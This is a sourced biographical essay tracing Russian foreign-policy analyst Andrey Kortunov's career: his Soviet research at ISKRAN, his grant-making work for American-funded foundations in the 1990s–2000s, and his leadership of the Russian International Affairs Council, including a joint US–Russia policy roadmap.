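# Andrey Kortunov: the career of a Russian foreign-policy analyst

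## Training and work as a Soviet specialist on the United States, 1979–1995

Andrey Kortunov (often spelled Andrei) is a Russian historian and foreign-policy analyst. He started out as a Soviet specialist on the United States and later ran Western-funded programmes in Russia. He was director general of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank whose founders include the foreign ministry, from 2011 to 2023, according to *Andrey Kortunov*, his author page at the Indian think tank NatStrat. He has worked in several of the places where Russians have studied and argued about the West since the late 1970s.

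Kortunov graduated in 1979 from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the foreign ministry's university. Many of its students became diplomats. Andrei Kozyrev, who was later Russia's foreign minister until 1996, graduated in 1974 and joined the ministry the same year, according to the Wilson Center's *Andrei Kozyrev*. Kortunov instead went into research, completing his postgraduate studies in 1982 at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies (ISKRAN), part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

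Georgy Arbatov founded ISKRAN in 1967 and led it until 1995. Its staff studied American and Canadian politics and foreign policy, trained postgraduates and, from 1970, published a monthly journal. The institute also had links to government, most directly through Arbatov, who advised five general secretaries of the Communist Party. It wrote for officials too. When the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research centre, published *Commonwealth Defense Arrangements and International Security* (1992), a paper by Rogov, Ivanov and other colleagues of Kortunov, it noted that ISKRAN often gave the government analysis of foreign-policy questions.

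It is harder to establish how much such analysis influenced policy. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, called his foreign-policy programme "new thinking". It involved less ideology, more attention to problems that all states share, and the idea that one country's security depends on that of its rivals. The American political scientists Kanet and Katner (1991) argue in *From New Thinking to the Fragmentation of Consensus in Soviet Foreign Policy* that the programme drew heavily on what Soviet academics had been discussing since the 1970s. A.V. Nikiforov gave a less flattering picture in ISKRAN's own journal in December 1987 (published in English in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *USA*, 1988). He complained that most Soviet works on foreign policy "rephrase, explain, and substantiate decisions which have already been made". He blamed secrecy, which left foreigners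 knowing more than Soviet scholars about Soviet military affairs, and the general assumption that anything in print on these subjects was the official view. Both accounts can be true if most scholars echoed policy and a few well-placed ones helped to shape it.

### Degrees and posts

The Institute for 21st Century Questions' *Andrey Kortunov*, the fullest of the short biographies, lists his 1979 degree, postgraduate study, PhD in history, and internships at the Soviet embassies in London and Washington and at the Soviet mission to the United Nations. The South China Morning Post's *Andrei Kortunov* and NatStrat's biography use almost the same wording, so their agreement confirms very little. None of the three dates the internships.

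The sources do not give the Soviet name of Kortunov's doctorate, but it was almost certainly the degree of candidate of historical sciences, the usual result of Soviet postgraduate study. English-language biographies tend to call this degree a "PhD". The Soviet doctor of sciences was a higher degree that scholars normally took much later, if at all. ISKRAN awarded Kortunov's degree, according to the biographical note to *Interview with Andrey Kortunov*, which Ivan Grek conducted in September 2021 for an oral-history project at Southern Methodist University in Texas. The interview covers US-Russian relations under George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, well after Kortunov's years at ISKRAN.

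Kortunov held posts at the institute from 1982 to 1995. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, lists the two senior ones, head of the foreign policy department and deputy director, without dates. He was a senior researcher in 1988, when he wrote his best-known Soviet article. By June 1991 he was director of a department for general problems of foreign policy, according to Kanet and Katner. The author's note in his *Strategic Relations Between the Former Soviet Republics* (1992) lists him as director of US foreign policy studies, which may be a different department or a different translation of the same department's name. The note doesn't mention a deputy directorship, so he probably became deputy director after April 1992.

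### Reassessing the Western threat

The 1988 article "Challenges to Security: Old and New" came out in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. Kortunov wrote it with Vitaly Zhurkin, then a deputy director of ISKRAN, and Sergei Karaganov, a section head. According to Goodman's summary in *Gorbachev and Soviet Policy in the Third World* (1990), the three argued that the danger of a deliberate nuclear attack was falling, but that regional conflicts might be making war more likely. They wrote that a state that relied on arms alone set its own security against everybody else's, so security had to come through negotiation and compromises that met some of the adversary's interests.

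This bore directly on the size of the Soviet armed forces, since the USSR could defend itself with smaller forces if the West was less of a threat than the military supposed. Kortunov and his colleagues also wrote about "reasonable sufficiency", the doctrine that a country needs only enough force for its defence. In March 1994 he told the interviewer Metta Spencer, in *Andrei Kortunov (political expert, USA/Canada Inst), 1994*, that the *Kommunist* piece had been groundbreaking. He recalled that because of where it appeared, people took it as a semi-official statement that even the military had to take into account. This is an author's own estimate of his influence, made six years later, but it fits Nikiforov's complaint that people read every published article as policy. That habit discouraged most scholars from writing anything new, and it gave unusual weight to the few who published new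 ideas in the right journal.

Goodman also says he presumes that Gorbachev and others used these arguments to explain the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the unilateral cuts in Soviet forces in Europe. The article could at most have helped justify the withdrawal from Afghanistan, because Gorbachev had told a party congress in 1986 that a schedule for bringing the troops home already existed.

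Later in 1988 Kortunov and Alexei Izyumov published "The USSR in the Changing World" in the Moscow journal *International Affairs*. According to Kanet and Katner, it argued, as Gorbachev did, that economic and technological weakness threatened the country's standing abroad. Fixing the economy would also require political reform, to make officials more responsive to economic reality. Kortunov was arguing for the leadership's course, while others in 1988 were much harsher about the Soviet record. Vyacheslav Dashichev, from another Academy institute, wrote that Moscow's aggressive policies since the war had provoked rival coalitions against it, and he accused Leonid Brezhnev of wasting the opportunities that nuclear parity had created. Kozyrev, still a foreign ministry official, blamed involvement in regional conflicts for "colossal losses".

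By 1990 the agreement behind the new foreign policy had broken down. Conservatives accused Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, of capitulating to the West. Foreign lending intensified the dispute. In March 1990 *Izvestia* reported that other countries owed the USSR 85.8 billion roubles, most of it lent to developing states that had little prospect of repaying soon. One writer, Andrei Kolosov, came close to proposing that Moscow drop all its commitments in the developing world, and an official of the party's International Department attacked him for it. Kortunov contributed to the debate that year with an article in *Literaturnaya gazeta* on what "state interests" meant in foreign policy and another, written with Izyumov, on clarifying the national interest. Kanet and Katner cite both alongside Shevardnadze's reply to his critics. These terms were themselves a change,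 since official doctrine had long derived foreign policy from class interests.

### Relations among the new states

By April 1992 the Soviet Union was gone, and Kortunov had just finished a fellowship at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. It was quite a distance to have travelled from *Kommunist* in four years. Heritage published his paper on the former Soviet republics that month; he had presented one with nearly the same title at the US National Defense University in March. (Heritage's website now lists a different author, but the byline on the paper is Kortunov's.)

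The generals in Moscow wanted to keep most of the old Soviet territory as one defence space. A central command would hold all the nuclear weapons and a large part of the conventional ones, leaving the republics with small self-defence units. President Boris Yeltsin had proposed something like NATO for the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that had replaced the union. Kortunov thought neither would work. A lasting alliance, he reasoned, needs members whose security interests overlap for the long term. States without such interests form temporary coalitions, like the one against Hitler, which fall apart when the job is done. NATO in 1949 had a common enemy and common values, which the CIS lacked. Its members all feared an uncontrolled break-up of the Soviet army, but only as a short-term worry, and a unified army was also dangerous because troops whom the republics'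 leaders did not control might stage a coup to restore the Soviet Union. He called Russia's insistence on joint forces self-defeating, because it revived old suspicions of Russian imperialism.

He expected four regional theatres to emerge instead (European, Caucasian, Central Asian and Far Eastern), with Russia the only former republic active in all of them.

In Europe the difficult case was Ukraine. The Baltic states and Belarus might accept what Kortunov called the Finnish model, after the 1948 treaty in which Finland took on certain security obligations towards Moscow while remaining sovereign. Ukraine was too big for that, and for the moment its army was stronger than Russia's. Its three military districts contained the best Soviet troops, while almost all the divisions in Russia stood at 50 to 60 per cent of combat strength. Kortunov proposed limits, mostly on Russia. European Russia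 would keep rough military parity with all the other European republics combined. Russia would station no more troops along its western borders than each neighbour had on the other side, and it would consult those neighbours before redeploying forces. The limits were meant to keep any republic from feeling threatened and Russia from feeling isolated.

Kortunov recommended a NATO-style alliance for Central Asia, with Russia in America's role and Kazakhstan as the key partner. Russia would offer nuclear protection against attack from the south, which meant reconsidering the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It would not have to join every conventional war or mediate in its allies' domestic disputes. The proposal was somewhat at odds with his case against a NATO for the whole CIS, since he conceded that the members would differ widely in their political systems and views on human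 rights. He argued that the Central Asian states needed an alliance because they faced stronger neighbours, such as Iran, Pakistan and China, and lacked the means to balance them alone.

Kortunov wanted Russia to stay out of the Caucasus as far as possible. He thought it was too late to prevent the wars there and that Russian diplomacy was too partial to mediate, so he preferred the United Nations or the European Community as mediators. In his view, Moscow should stop sending arms and reach political settlements with its restive regions in the North Caucasus.

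Rogov and other colleagues at ISKRAN were less keen on the Central Asian connection. Writing about a possible confederation, they saw little sense in Russia financing underdeveloped Central Asian economies while accepting their political claims. At first, events matched Kortunov's view on this point. On 15 May 1992, four weeks after his paper, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Armenia signed a collective security treaty in Tashkent. Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova did not sign. Of the six signatories, only Armenia did not fit his scheme. The Finnish model fared worse. He had seen that the western republics would try to join Western security structures, but he also thought the Baltic states might settle for bilateral treaties with Moscow. They joined NATO in 2004.

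Kortunov saw the question of how deeply to get involved in the south as part of a much older Russian argument. Westernizers held that Russia was a European country trying to return to Europe, and should give up whatever prevented this, including its ties with radical regimes in the Third World. Slavophiles held that it was a separate civilisation that would always be a junior partner in the West and should keep its options open. He found the same division inside Gorbachev's team during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, when Shevardnadze backed the American-led coalition and Yevgeny Primakov wanted an independent policy that would let Moscow mediate. Kortunov declined to predict which side would win, but thought much would depend on the economy. He expected successful market reform to move Russia closer to Europe, and failure to leave it with the problems and outlook of a Third World country.

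His policy recommendations were less neutral. He considered three solutions to the ethnic conflicts within and between the republics. He thought redrawing borders would spread instability into Central Europe and the Middle East, and exchanging populations would create masses of embittered repatriates and make a reactionary dictatorship in Russia more likely. The remaining option was mutual guarantees of minority rights, including territorial autonomy, but he doubted that the republics would agree to them without strong outside pressure. He therefore urged Western governments to tie diplomatic relations, aid and investment to how each new state, including Russia, treated its minorities and whether it kept the Soviet Union's human-rights and arms-control commitments. In his own paper's terms this was a Westernizer's programme, but he also proposed a military alliance with Central Asia, which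 few Westernizers would have done.

### Teaching in the United States and the Yeltsin claim

Kortunov also taught at American universities, but sources differ on where and in what role. The Wilson Center's *Andrey Kortunov* lists professorships at the University of Miami and at Lewis & Clark College in Portland, Oregon, where he taught Russian foreign policy, and an affiliation with the University of California, Berkeley. The Asan Institute lists him as a visiting professor at both Berkeley and Miami and doesn't mention Lewis & Clark. Neither gives dates, so he may have done some of this teaching after he left ISKRAN.

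*Andrey Kortunov*, a guest page on the website of the California public radio station KCRW, lists him as a former foreign-policy adviser to Yeltsin and to the Russian parliament's committee on international relations. It gives no dates or job title, and the longer biographies from the Wilson Center and the Asan Institute mention neither role, so the claim rests on KCRW alone until a second source is found. Some contact is plausible, because ISKRAN supplied the government with analysis. Rogov and colleagues also describe a group of civilian experts who worked with the chairman of the parliament's foreign affairs committee to draft an alternative defence plan for the CIS in December 1991, though they do not name Kortunov as a member. A broadcaster's two-line biography could easily describe occasional advice of that sort as being "adviser to President Yeltsin".

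He left ISKRAN in 1995, the year Arbatov's directorship ended. By then he had founded the Moscow Public Science Foundation, a grant-making organization, and was its first president.

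## Foundations and education programmes, 1990s–2011

Kortunov moved into grant-making when Russian scholars badly needed grants. The Soviet state had paid generously for institutes, libraries, journals and publishing houses, and most of that money disappeared after 1991. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Strengthening Scholarship and Research in the Former Soviet Union* (2008), the American foundation's review of its own programme, describes academics who were free of political control but too poor to do good research. Many emigrated or found other work, and low salaries put younger people off academic careers. Moscow planned a Russian Fund for Basic Research on the American model, with initial funding of 300 to 400 million roubles, but in 1992 *Physics Today* questioned whether Russia could raise the money and what it would be worth by the time it arrived.

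The Hungarian-American financier George Soros was among the first foreigners to help. His Cultural Initiative Foundation opened in Moscow in 1989 and became the Open Society Institute in 1995. *Almighty Soros?* (Khokhlova and Klimentov, 2026) gives a total of over $200 million for the projects he backed in Russia in the 1990s. They ranged from the study of ancient languages to tuberculosis in prisons, and over $24 million went to secondary education between 1992 and 2000. The Forward's *Soros Pulls the Plug on Russia's Open Society Institute* gives a far higher total, $1 billion over 15 years. That figure covers a few more years and may include other Soros organisations, but the gap is too wide to explain with confidence.

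His best-known programme funded new humanities textbooks, which Eduard Dneprov, Russia's education minister, wanted in 1992 but had no budget for. Soros's foundation put up $5 million for an open competition. The ministry invited the judges, the foundation approved them, and they picked 250 of 2,000 applications without knowing who had written them. Soviet-era authors still held most of the textbook market, so Soros proposed another competition for independent authors and small publishers. Schools tried out the most promising drafts, and the foundation paid another $5 million for revisions. It then helped to distribute up to 10,000 copies of the winning books to more than 100 schools, where teachers chose among them and were paid for their comments. A further $5 million subsidised sales in eight regions whose authorities were open to working with Westerners, which left poorer and less friendly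 regions further behind.

Khokhlova and Klimentov conclude that Russian liberals led the reform of history teaching and that Soros paid for it without dictating the content. They don't mention Kortunov, who worked mostly with universities. Their article is good evidence about the conditions he worked in, but it doesn't show how much freedom he had in his own programmes.

### The university centres

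The Moscow Public Science Foundation, which Kortunov had founded by 1995, began with modest grants. The MacArthur Foundation's grants database page, *Moscow Public Science Foundation*, lists three awards totalling $227,435. Two awards from 1996 provided $30,000 for a social science summer school and $27,740 for a conference on international security. A 1997 award provided $169,695 over two years to train young scholars from the regions in peace and security studies, a subject still close to Kortunov's own field.

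He soon became involved in a much larger project, which began in 1998 when Carnegie and MacArthur commissioned the Kennan Institute, the Russian studies programme of the Wilson Center in Washington, to find out what the social sciences and humanities needed in the former Soviet Union. Blair Ruble, the institute's director, recalled in Carnegie Corporation of New York's review that pay was the main complaint in hundreds of interviews. He came to see isolation as the more serious problem, because the networks that had connected scholars across the country had fallen apart. Grants to individuals would not rebuild them, and no foundation could afford to reform the whole university system. Ruble and his colleagues therefore proposed research centres at universities, which would bring scholars together and support journals and discussion groups.

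Carnegie awarded $2.4 million over two years for the first three centres, and the Kennan Institute and Kortunov's foundation shared the grant and the administration. The Wilson Center's announcement is undated, but the programme started in 2000. In the announcement, Deana Arsenian, the Carnegie officer in charge, said there was "no doubt" that Kortunov's experience, combined with Ruble's analysis, would make the strategy a success. Such praise is common in press releases, but this is one of the few datable sources from the period in which a funder names him and says what it wanted him for.

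A governing board chose the universities. Its members were representatives of the sponsors and organisers, and academic advisers from Russia and abroad. There were three rounds, with up to 90 applications in each, and Ruble remembered the arguments as "very contentious". Some members preferred universities with a proven record and others preferred the most inventive proposals, so the board chose a mixture. According to the Wilson Center, the first winners were Tomsk, with a proposal on Russia's integration into the world community; Ural State University in Yekaterinburg, on tolerance; and Voronezh, on culture in contemporary society. Six more followed, from Kaliningrad to Vladivostok. The centres gave scholars fellowships for research in Russia and for academic meetings abroad.

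Kortunov also worked on higher education for Soros's Open Society Institute. According to Salzburg Global Seminar's biography of him, he was executive director of a project called "Education Development in Russia" at its Moscow office, and later a member of the institute's educational board. The biography gives no dates for either post. The project was probably all or part of the institute's "Megaproject", which was meant to strengthen humanities and social science departments at regional universities. The Wilson Center describes the Carnegie centres as building on the Megaproject's work. If the two projects were linked in this way, Kortunov worked on the same problem with funding from two American sources.

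By 2005 the ISE-Center, which Carnegie calls the INO Center after its Russian initials, was running the Russian side of the programme. Kortunov was president there too, so the change of organisation may have made little practical difference. The MacArthur Foundation's 2007 report on its Russian work records a four-year grant of $1.6 million to the ISE-Center in 2005. In all, the centres received nearly $16 million for the years to 2010, mostly from Carnegie, with additional support from MacArthur and the Russian education ministry.

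The main evidence of what the money achieved is an evaluation that Mark Johnson carried out in 2006–07 and summarised in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Research, Scholarship and Collaboration* (2009). He counted hundreds of academic publications under the ISE-Center's editorial supervision and singled out Yekaterinburg's research on tolerance and human rights. The director of the Voronezh centre and one of the leaders in Kaliningrad later became rectors of their universities. Other centres struggled to maintain the quality of their research or keep foreign partners. The Saratov centre was caught up in a bitter dispute after 2006 between new university leaders and the younger scholars around the centre's director. Johnson thought local leadership mattered most, which suggests there was a limit to what managers in Moscow could do.

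Carnegie paid for both the programme and the evaluation, which somewhat weakens Johnson's overall verdict that the programme was "quite successful". The ministry later created four more centres on the same model and funded them entirely itself, which is more persuasive evidence.

The MacArthur Foundation credits two programmes with supporting over 3,000 students and 2,000 scholars and producing more than 5,000 research publications. These totals are harder to use because a different organisation ran 20 of the 29 centres involved, all in the natural sciences.

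### Two loose ends in the biographies

Salzburg Global Seminar also lists Kortunov as a "counselor" to MacArthur, again without dates or any description of the work. MacArthur spent nearly $131 million in Russia between 1992 and 2007, and it gave money to at least two organisations that he ran. The biography doesn't make clear whether he was advising the foundation at the time of those grants, or whether his advice had anything to do with grants at all. It also mixes details from different periods, listing him as president of the New Eurasia Foundation, a job he took in 2004, and as serving "until recently" at ISKRAN, which he had left in 1995.

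According to the Carnegie Council's short biography, Kortunov once chaired a body called the "Russian Science Foundation" and also ran its Moscow branch. This can't be the state funding agency that now has that name, because Simachev, Zasimova and Kurbanov, in *Grant Research Support in Russia*, date that agency's first competition to 2014, when Kortunov had been at RIAC for three years. More likely there was an earlier, non-governmental body of the same name, and its Moscow branch may have become the Moscow Public Science Foundation. No source confirms the connection, so it would be unsafe to count the chairmanship as a separate post.

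### How the New Eurasia Foundation began

Around the time of a Moscow press conference on 9 June, Soros announced that he was closing the Open Society Institute in Russia. The Forward's article doesn't give the year, but the events in it point to 2003. He estimated that two-thirds of his giving had gone on things the Russian government ought to pay for, such as scientists' salaries and textbooks. With the budget in surplus and the economy growing at over 6 per cent, he no longer thought it right to "subsidize the Russian state". The Russian offices of the Open Society Institute and the Eurasia Foundation, which the US government had launched in 1992, would merge into a new body. Soros would give it $1 million a year and take no part in running it.

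This was almost certainly the plan that led to the New Eurasia Foundation, though the result differed from it. The founders signed the papers on 21 April 2004 at a Rockefeller estate in New York State, and Alliance magazine reported that Kortunov was acting president. The founders were the Eurasia Foundation, the Madariaga European Foundation in Brussels, and the Dynasty Foundation, which the Russian businessman Dmitry Zimin chaired. The Open Society Institute was only a donor, according to the Eurasia Foundation's 2004 annual report.

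According to the same annual report, preparation took two years, which would include the summer of 2003. The report also lists the same Moscow address and telephone number for the new foundation as for the Eurasia Foundation's regional office. New Eurasia therefore looks like a successor to that office, with a new name and a Russian legal identity. The only traceable links to Soros are a donation and Kortunov himself, who had run an education project for the Open Society Institute. That experience may be part of the reason he got the job, but no source indicates that the institute's staff or programmes moved with him.

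New Eurasia registered in Moscow in June 2004 and started work in October. The US government committed $25 million over three years, and Zimin pledged an initial $750,000. Javier Solana of the Madariaga foundation, who was then the European Union's foreign-policy chief, agreed to try to raise $10 million in Europe. These sums total less than $36 million, but Alliance magazine reported pledges of more than $50 million. The higher figure may include contributions from other foundations and the European money meant to match them. Either way, the American government was by far the largest backer at the start. The donors also included the Norwegian and British foreign ministries, a Russian aluminium company, a pulp mill and the regional government of Saratov.

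New Eurasia's remit extended beyond higher education to local government, small business and independent media. Two grants from the Mott Foundation, another American donor, supported this broader work. Mott's *Community Schools in Russia* records $250,000 for 2007–09 to expand a network that helped schools become centres of local life. The network already had support centres in 18 regions, and New Eurasia was to add at least three more in the north-west. Mott's *Community Universities* records $200,000 for 2008–10 to help regional universities identify and respond to their communities' needs. Both documents describe plans, and evidence of results is missing.

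### The argument over foreign money

Communists and nationalists objected to Soros from the start. Khokhlova and Klimentov trace the accusations against him to a KGB memorandum from the late 1980s. In January 1995 the newspaper *Nezavisimaya gazeta* published documents, supposedly from the FSB security service, that called his foundation a "branch of the CIA" and exaggerated the size of its projects. The parliamentary committee on education and science held hearings and asked the FSB to comment, but got no answer. The committee ended by thanking Soros for supporting Russian science and recommending tax breaks for his foundation. The FSB then announced that it would keep the foundation under surveillance.

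The fight over textbooks was fiercer. Alexander Kreder's *The History of the Twentieth Century*, a Soros-funded book that sold over two million copies, described Stalin and other Soviet leaders as "arsonists of war" who had enabled Hitler's aggression. Communist deputies also complained that it neglected Stalingrad and Kursk. Kreder and his publisher replied that it was a textbook of foreign history and that a companion volume was meant to cover the Eastern Front. In July 1995 parliament banned foreigners from helping to develop school history courses, but this did not affect Kreder, who was a Russian professor from Saratov. Between 1997 and 1999 the regional parliaments of Voronezh, Tula and Ulyanovsk advised schools against Soros-funded textbooks. Voronezh's state university nevertheless applied for a Carnegie centre and was among the first three to win one soon afterwards.

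The funders argued in their defence that Russia would otherwise lose a generation of scholars, and that a nuclear-armed country in upheaval needed people who could study its problems. They were also open about wanting to change Russia. Carnegie Corporation of New York hoped to help the former Soviet states become "mature democracies", and the Wilson Center listed integrating scholars "into the West" among the aims of the university centres. The only evidence for the CIA story was documents of doubtful origin. But the milder complaint, that Americans were paying to make Russian intellectual life more liberal and Western, fairly described the funders' stated aims.

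Whether that amounted to foreign control depends on who made the decisions. In Kortunov's university programme, unlike the textbook competitions, foreign sponsors had seats on the board that selected the centres. Ruble called the project a true partnership in which "everything is evenly divided", though the funding can't have been, since Carnegie was the main donor. But the Russian ministry was a partner from the beginning, and the research was hardly subversive. The Irkutsk centre, describing its work in Russian in a local university journal, listed studies of Siberia's place in world politics, its traditional cultures and its mix of peoples, and offered the results to regional officials. It also said that combining foreign and ministry funding allowed it to respect national interests. The centre had an obvious reason to say so, but its account and the ministry's decision to pay for four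 centres of its own suggest that the state knew what the Americans were funding and, for most of the 2000s, approved.

That tolerance ended after Kortunov moved to RIAC. A law of July 2012 required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as "foreign agents". In September the government ordered the US Agency for International Development, New Eurasia's largest early donor, to stop work in Russia by 1 October. In May 2015 a new law allowed prosecutors to ban foreign organisations as "undesirable". That month the justice ministry put Dynasty on the foreign-agent register, although the money was Zimin's own, which he kept abroad, and Dynasty closed that summer. In July the upper house of parliament put MacArthur, Mott and Soros's foundation on a list of candidates for a ban. MacArthur announced within weeks that it would close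 its Moscow office, and in November prosecutors banned Soros's foundations. By then the state was giving grants to non-profit groups through several intermediary organisations, which critics accused of favouritism. A single Presidential Grants Foundation replaced them in April 2017, according to The Russia Program's *Outsourcing Social Policy, Controlling Civil Society*.

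## Leading the Russian International Affairs Council, 2011–2022

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the creation of RIAC on 2 February 2010. RIAC's *General Information* gives the order number as 59-rp. *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives it as 50-rp, which is almost certainly a misprint, since two earlier annual reports also have 59. The five founders were the foreign ministry, the ministry of education and science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, and the news agency Interfax.

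The Russian state set up the council, which started work in 2011 with Kortunov as director general. He had previously spent more than fifteen years distributing mostly foreign grants. In that year's annual report, RIAC (2014) described its mission as contributing to Russia's prosperity "through integration into the global world", by linking the state with experts, business and civil society. The wording had hardly changed by 2023, despite changes in Russia's relations with much of the world.

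### Who ran the council

RIAC's annual report *Годовой отчет 2018* (2018) gives the fullest description of the council's governing bodies. The highest is the general meeting, which then had 160 members. It elects the president and the director general and approves the budget. A board of trustees checks that the council keeps to the aims in its charter. A presidium of five to fifteen people, who serve four-year terms, holds day-to-day authority. The president leads the presidium, and the director general has a vote on it.

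In 2014 Yevgeny Primakov, once a member of Gorbachev's team, chaired the council's trustees, and Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, was an ordinary trustee. Lavrov was chairman by November 2017. The council's president was Igor Ivanov, foreign minister from 1998 to 2004. Kortunov was the chief executive and oversaw a programme department and an administrative department.

According to RIAC's account of its general meeting on 28 November 2017, held in the foreign ministry's Reception House, Lavrov opened the meeting, Ivanov reviewed the year and set out the main lines for the next one, and Kortunov went through the plans for individual projects. RIAC describes a similar division of work at a later meeting, where Ivanov reported on 2019 and Kortunov presented the work planned for 2020. Kortunov probably had a good deal of say over topics, authors and partners, but he answered to people with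 far more political influence.

In 2014 the council's six-man presidium included a deputy foreign minister, Aleksei Meshkov, and Vladimir Putin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov. The wider membership was more mixed. In 2018 it included ambassadors, generals, bankers and Margarita Simonyan, the editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT. Other members were Dmitry Trenin, who ran the Moscow centre of an American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, and the economist Vladislav Inozemtsev, a frequent critic of the government.

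Kortunov would have known several of the council's members from ISKRAN. Vitaly Zhurkin and Sergei Karaganov, his co-authors on the 1988 *Kommunist* article, belonged to the council, and Sergey Rogov sat on the academic council that advised it on research and publishing.

### A small budget, mostly from the state

RIAC had 130.2 million roubles in 2018, or about $2 million at that year's exchange rate. The US government alone had promised Kortunov's previous employer, the New Eurasia Foundation, about four times as much a year. RIAC's 2018 report lists its sources of funding as a subsidy, membership dues, commercial activity and donations. The 2014 report has no financial section, so the council's early funding is harder to trace.

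The 2023 report lists the same four sources and gives four sums under the heading "2022": 84.9 million roubles, 3.35 million, 2.08 million and about 150,000, for a total of 90.5 million. The largest is almost certainly the subsidy, which in a Russian non-profit's accounts normally means money from the state budget. If so, the state supplied roughly 94 per cent of the total. If the 2018 figure covers the same things, the budget had shrunk by about 30 per cent since then, even before inflation.

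### Reports, universities and talks abroad

The council's output grew quickly under Kortunov. In 2014 it held more than 60 events and published four reports, ten working papers and three books. In 2018 it held more than 150 events and issued 38 printed publications, eight of them joint reports or papers with foreign partners. Annual visits to its website rose from one million to three million over the same period.

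RIAC's work with universities continued what Kortunov had done at the foundations, on a more modest scale. Its corporate members included universities in Tomsk, Yekaterinburg and Kaliningrad, three cities where he had helped to run research centres with Carnegie Corporation money. RIAC staff assessed the universities' English-language websites, recommended changes and trained the people who ran them, but RIAC did not fund research centres there. Ivan Timofeev, the programme director, thought that poor use of the internet partly explained why Russian universities did badly in international rankings and struggled to attract foreign students. RIAC also took interns, 56 in 2014 and 67 in 2018, including some from the United States and Germany.

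Kortunov seems to have spent much of his time on track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without negotiating for their governments. In July 2018 he was in Berlin for the fifth meeting of a US–Russian dialogue on the Middle East. The Middle East Institute in Washington had organised it with a research centre of the US Defense Department, and a small group of regional specialists took part. In June that year, RIAC held a seminar with Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, on nuclear relations and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal.

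The European programme was at least as busy, and RIAC met representatives of the European Union more than ten times in 2018. That year it also published the second part of a report on Russian–British security relations with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, while the two governments were expelling each other's diplomats after the Salisbury poisonings. A working group with Germany's Körber Foundation met for the seventh and last time in April 2018. Kortunov also opened a seminar with a former French ambassador to Syria on Franco-Russian cooperation in the Middle East.

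RIAC's talks with Chinese institutes were more often about new projects than its talks with Western partners, which were largely about limiting damage. RIAC's 2014 recommendations on Asia included Chinese investment in high-speed railways, more direct trade between the yuan and the rouble, and seminars on Chinese etiquette for Russians attending joint events. In May 2018 Kortunov opened a meeting with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences on the Middle East, at which the two sides discussed Russia and China's growing influence there as the American role declined.

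The council's experts were enthusiastic about China, but they also wanted Russia to answer "tendentious information" about itself from Chinese polemicists, and to help settle territorial disputes in the South China Sea, especially the one between China and Vietnam. In the 2014 report's section on cybersecurity, they were frank about the reason for moving closer to China: Russian diplomacy was "in urgent need of support" from a partner that powerful.

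### The roadmap for US–Russian relations

RIAC's best-documented joint project began in the autumn of 2015 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. US-Russian relations were already bad because of Ukraine, and Russia's military campaign in Syria was making them worse. After a first meeting of specialists and current and former officials, the organisers asked the participants to write short policy papers in pairs, one Russian and one American. Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the project.

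Kortunov and Olga Oliker, the editor on the American side, published the results in *A Roadmap for U.S.-Russia Relations* (2017). Their introduction is also a good statement of Kortunov's position on the United States at the time. They started from the premise that the two countries still had some common interests and that certain dangers could be dealt with only if both governments worked on them. They therefore looked for areas where the two sides had to cooperate, rather than all those where they could. They did not value cooperation for its own sake or simply as a way to end the standoff.

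The roadmap proposed a list of specific arrangements, rather than a partnership, between two governments that would go on disagreeing about most things. This was close to the distinction Kortunov had drawn in 1992 between temporary coalitions and lasting alliances.

PONARS Eurasia's *A Roadmap for U.S.-Russia Relations*, a notice from an academic network to which two of the contributors belonged, counts ten American and nine Russian authors. They covered eight subjects:

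| Subject | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | Business dialogue while sanctions lasted; a joint economic commission if they ended |
| Energy | Technical and scientific work, to keep the subject out of politics |
| The Arctic | Military restraint; voluntary shipping rules in the Bering Strait; a fisheries agreement |
| European security | Measures against accidents such as mid-air collisions; talks on Ukraine in every available format |
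| The Middle East | Joint plans for rebuilding Syria; coordination of policy towards Kurdish parties |
| Strategic stability | Arms talks with missile defence and advanced conventional weapons on the table; parallel unilateral steps |
| Cybersecurity | Continued talks; joint work against cyber crime and terrorist use of the internet |
| Terrorism | A working group on radicalisation and foreign fighters; exchange of information on terrorist finance |

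Some of these disagreements came from differing definitions. Rogov and the American arms-control specialist Sharon Squassoni discussed "strategic stability", which in Washington meant mainly that neither side had reason to build more nuclear weapons. In Moscow it meant parity in military power as a whole. A missile-defence system could therefore look defensive to one side and strategic to the other, and a treaty limited to nuclear warheads would leave out much of what worried the Russians.

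The method failed on cybersecurity. Russian experts considered cyber weapons comparable to weapons of mass destruction and wanted to stigmatise their use. In the American view, states could use them legitimately within the existing laws of war. The US government had also found that Russia tried to influence the 2016 election, partly with hacked material. James Lewis and Pavel Sharikov ended up writing separate chapters, which Kortunov and Oliker printed side by side to show how much work was left.

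The larger argument has a weakness too. According to the executive summary, small, practical agreements can stabilise the whole relationship and act as a buffer against conflict, but the report contains little evidence for this. Cooperation in the Arctic had survived fairly well, yet the same summary described it as unlikely to repair the relationship. Official platforms for cooperation on terrorism had been suspended since 2014, although both countries regarded terrorism as a serious threat. American exports to Russia fell from $11.1 billion in 2013 to $7.1 billion in 2015, partly because of sanctions. In each case the political quarrel seems to have affected the practical work more than the other way round. The narrower claim, that both countries would be worse off if they stopped working together on shared dangers, is better supported.

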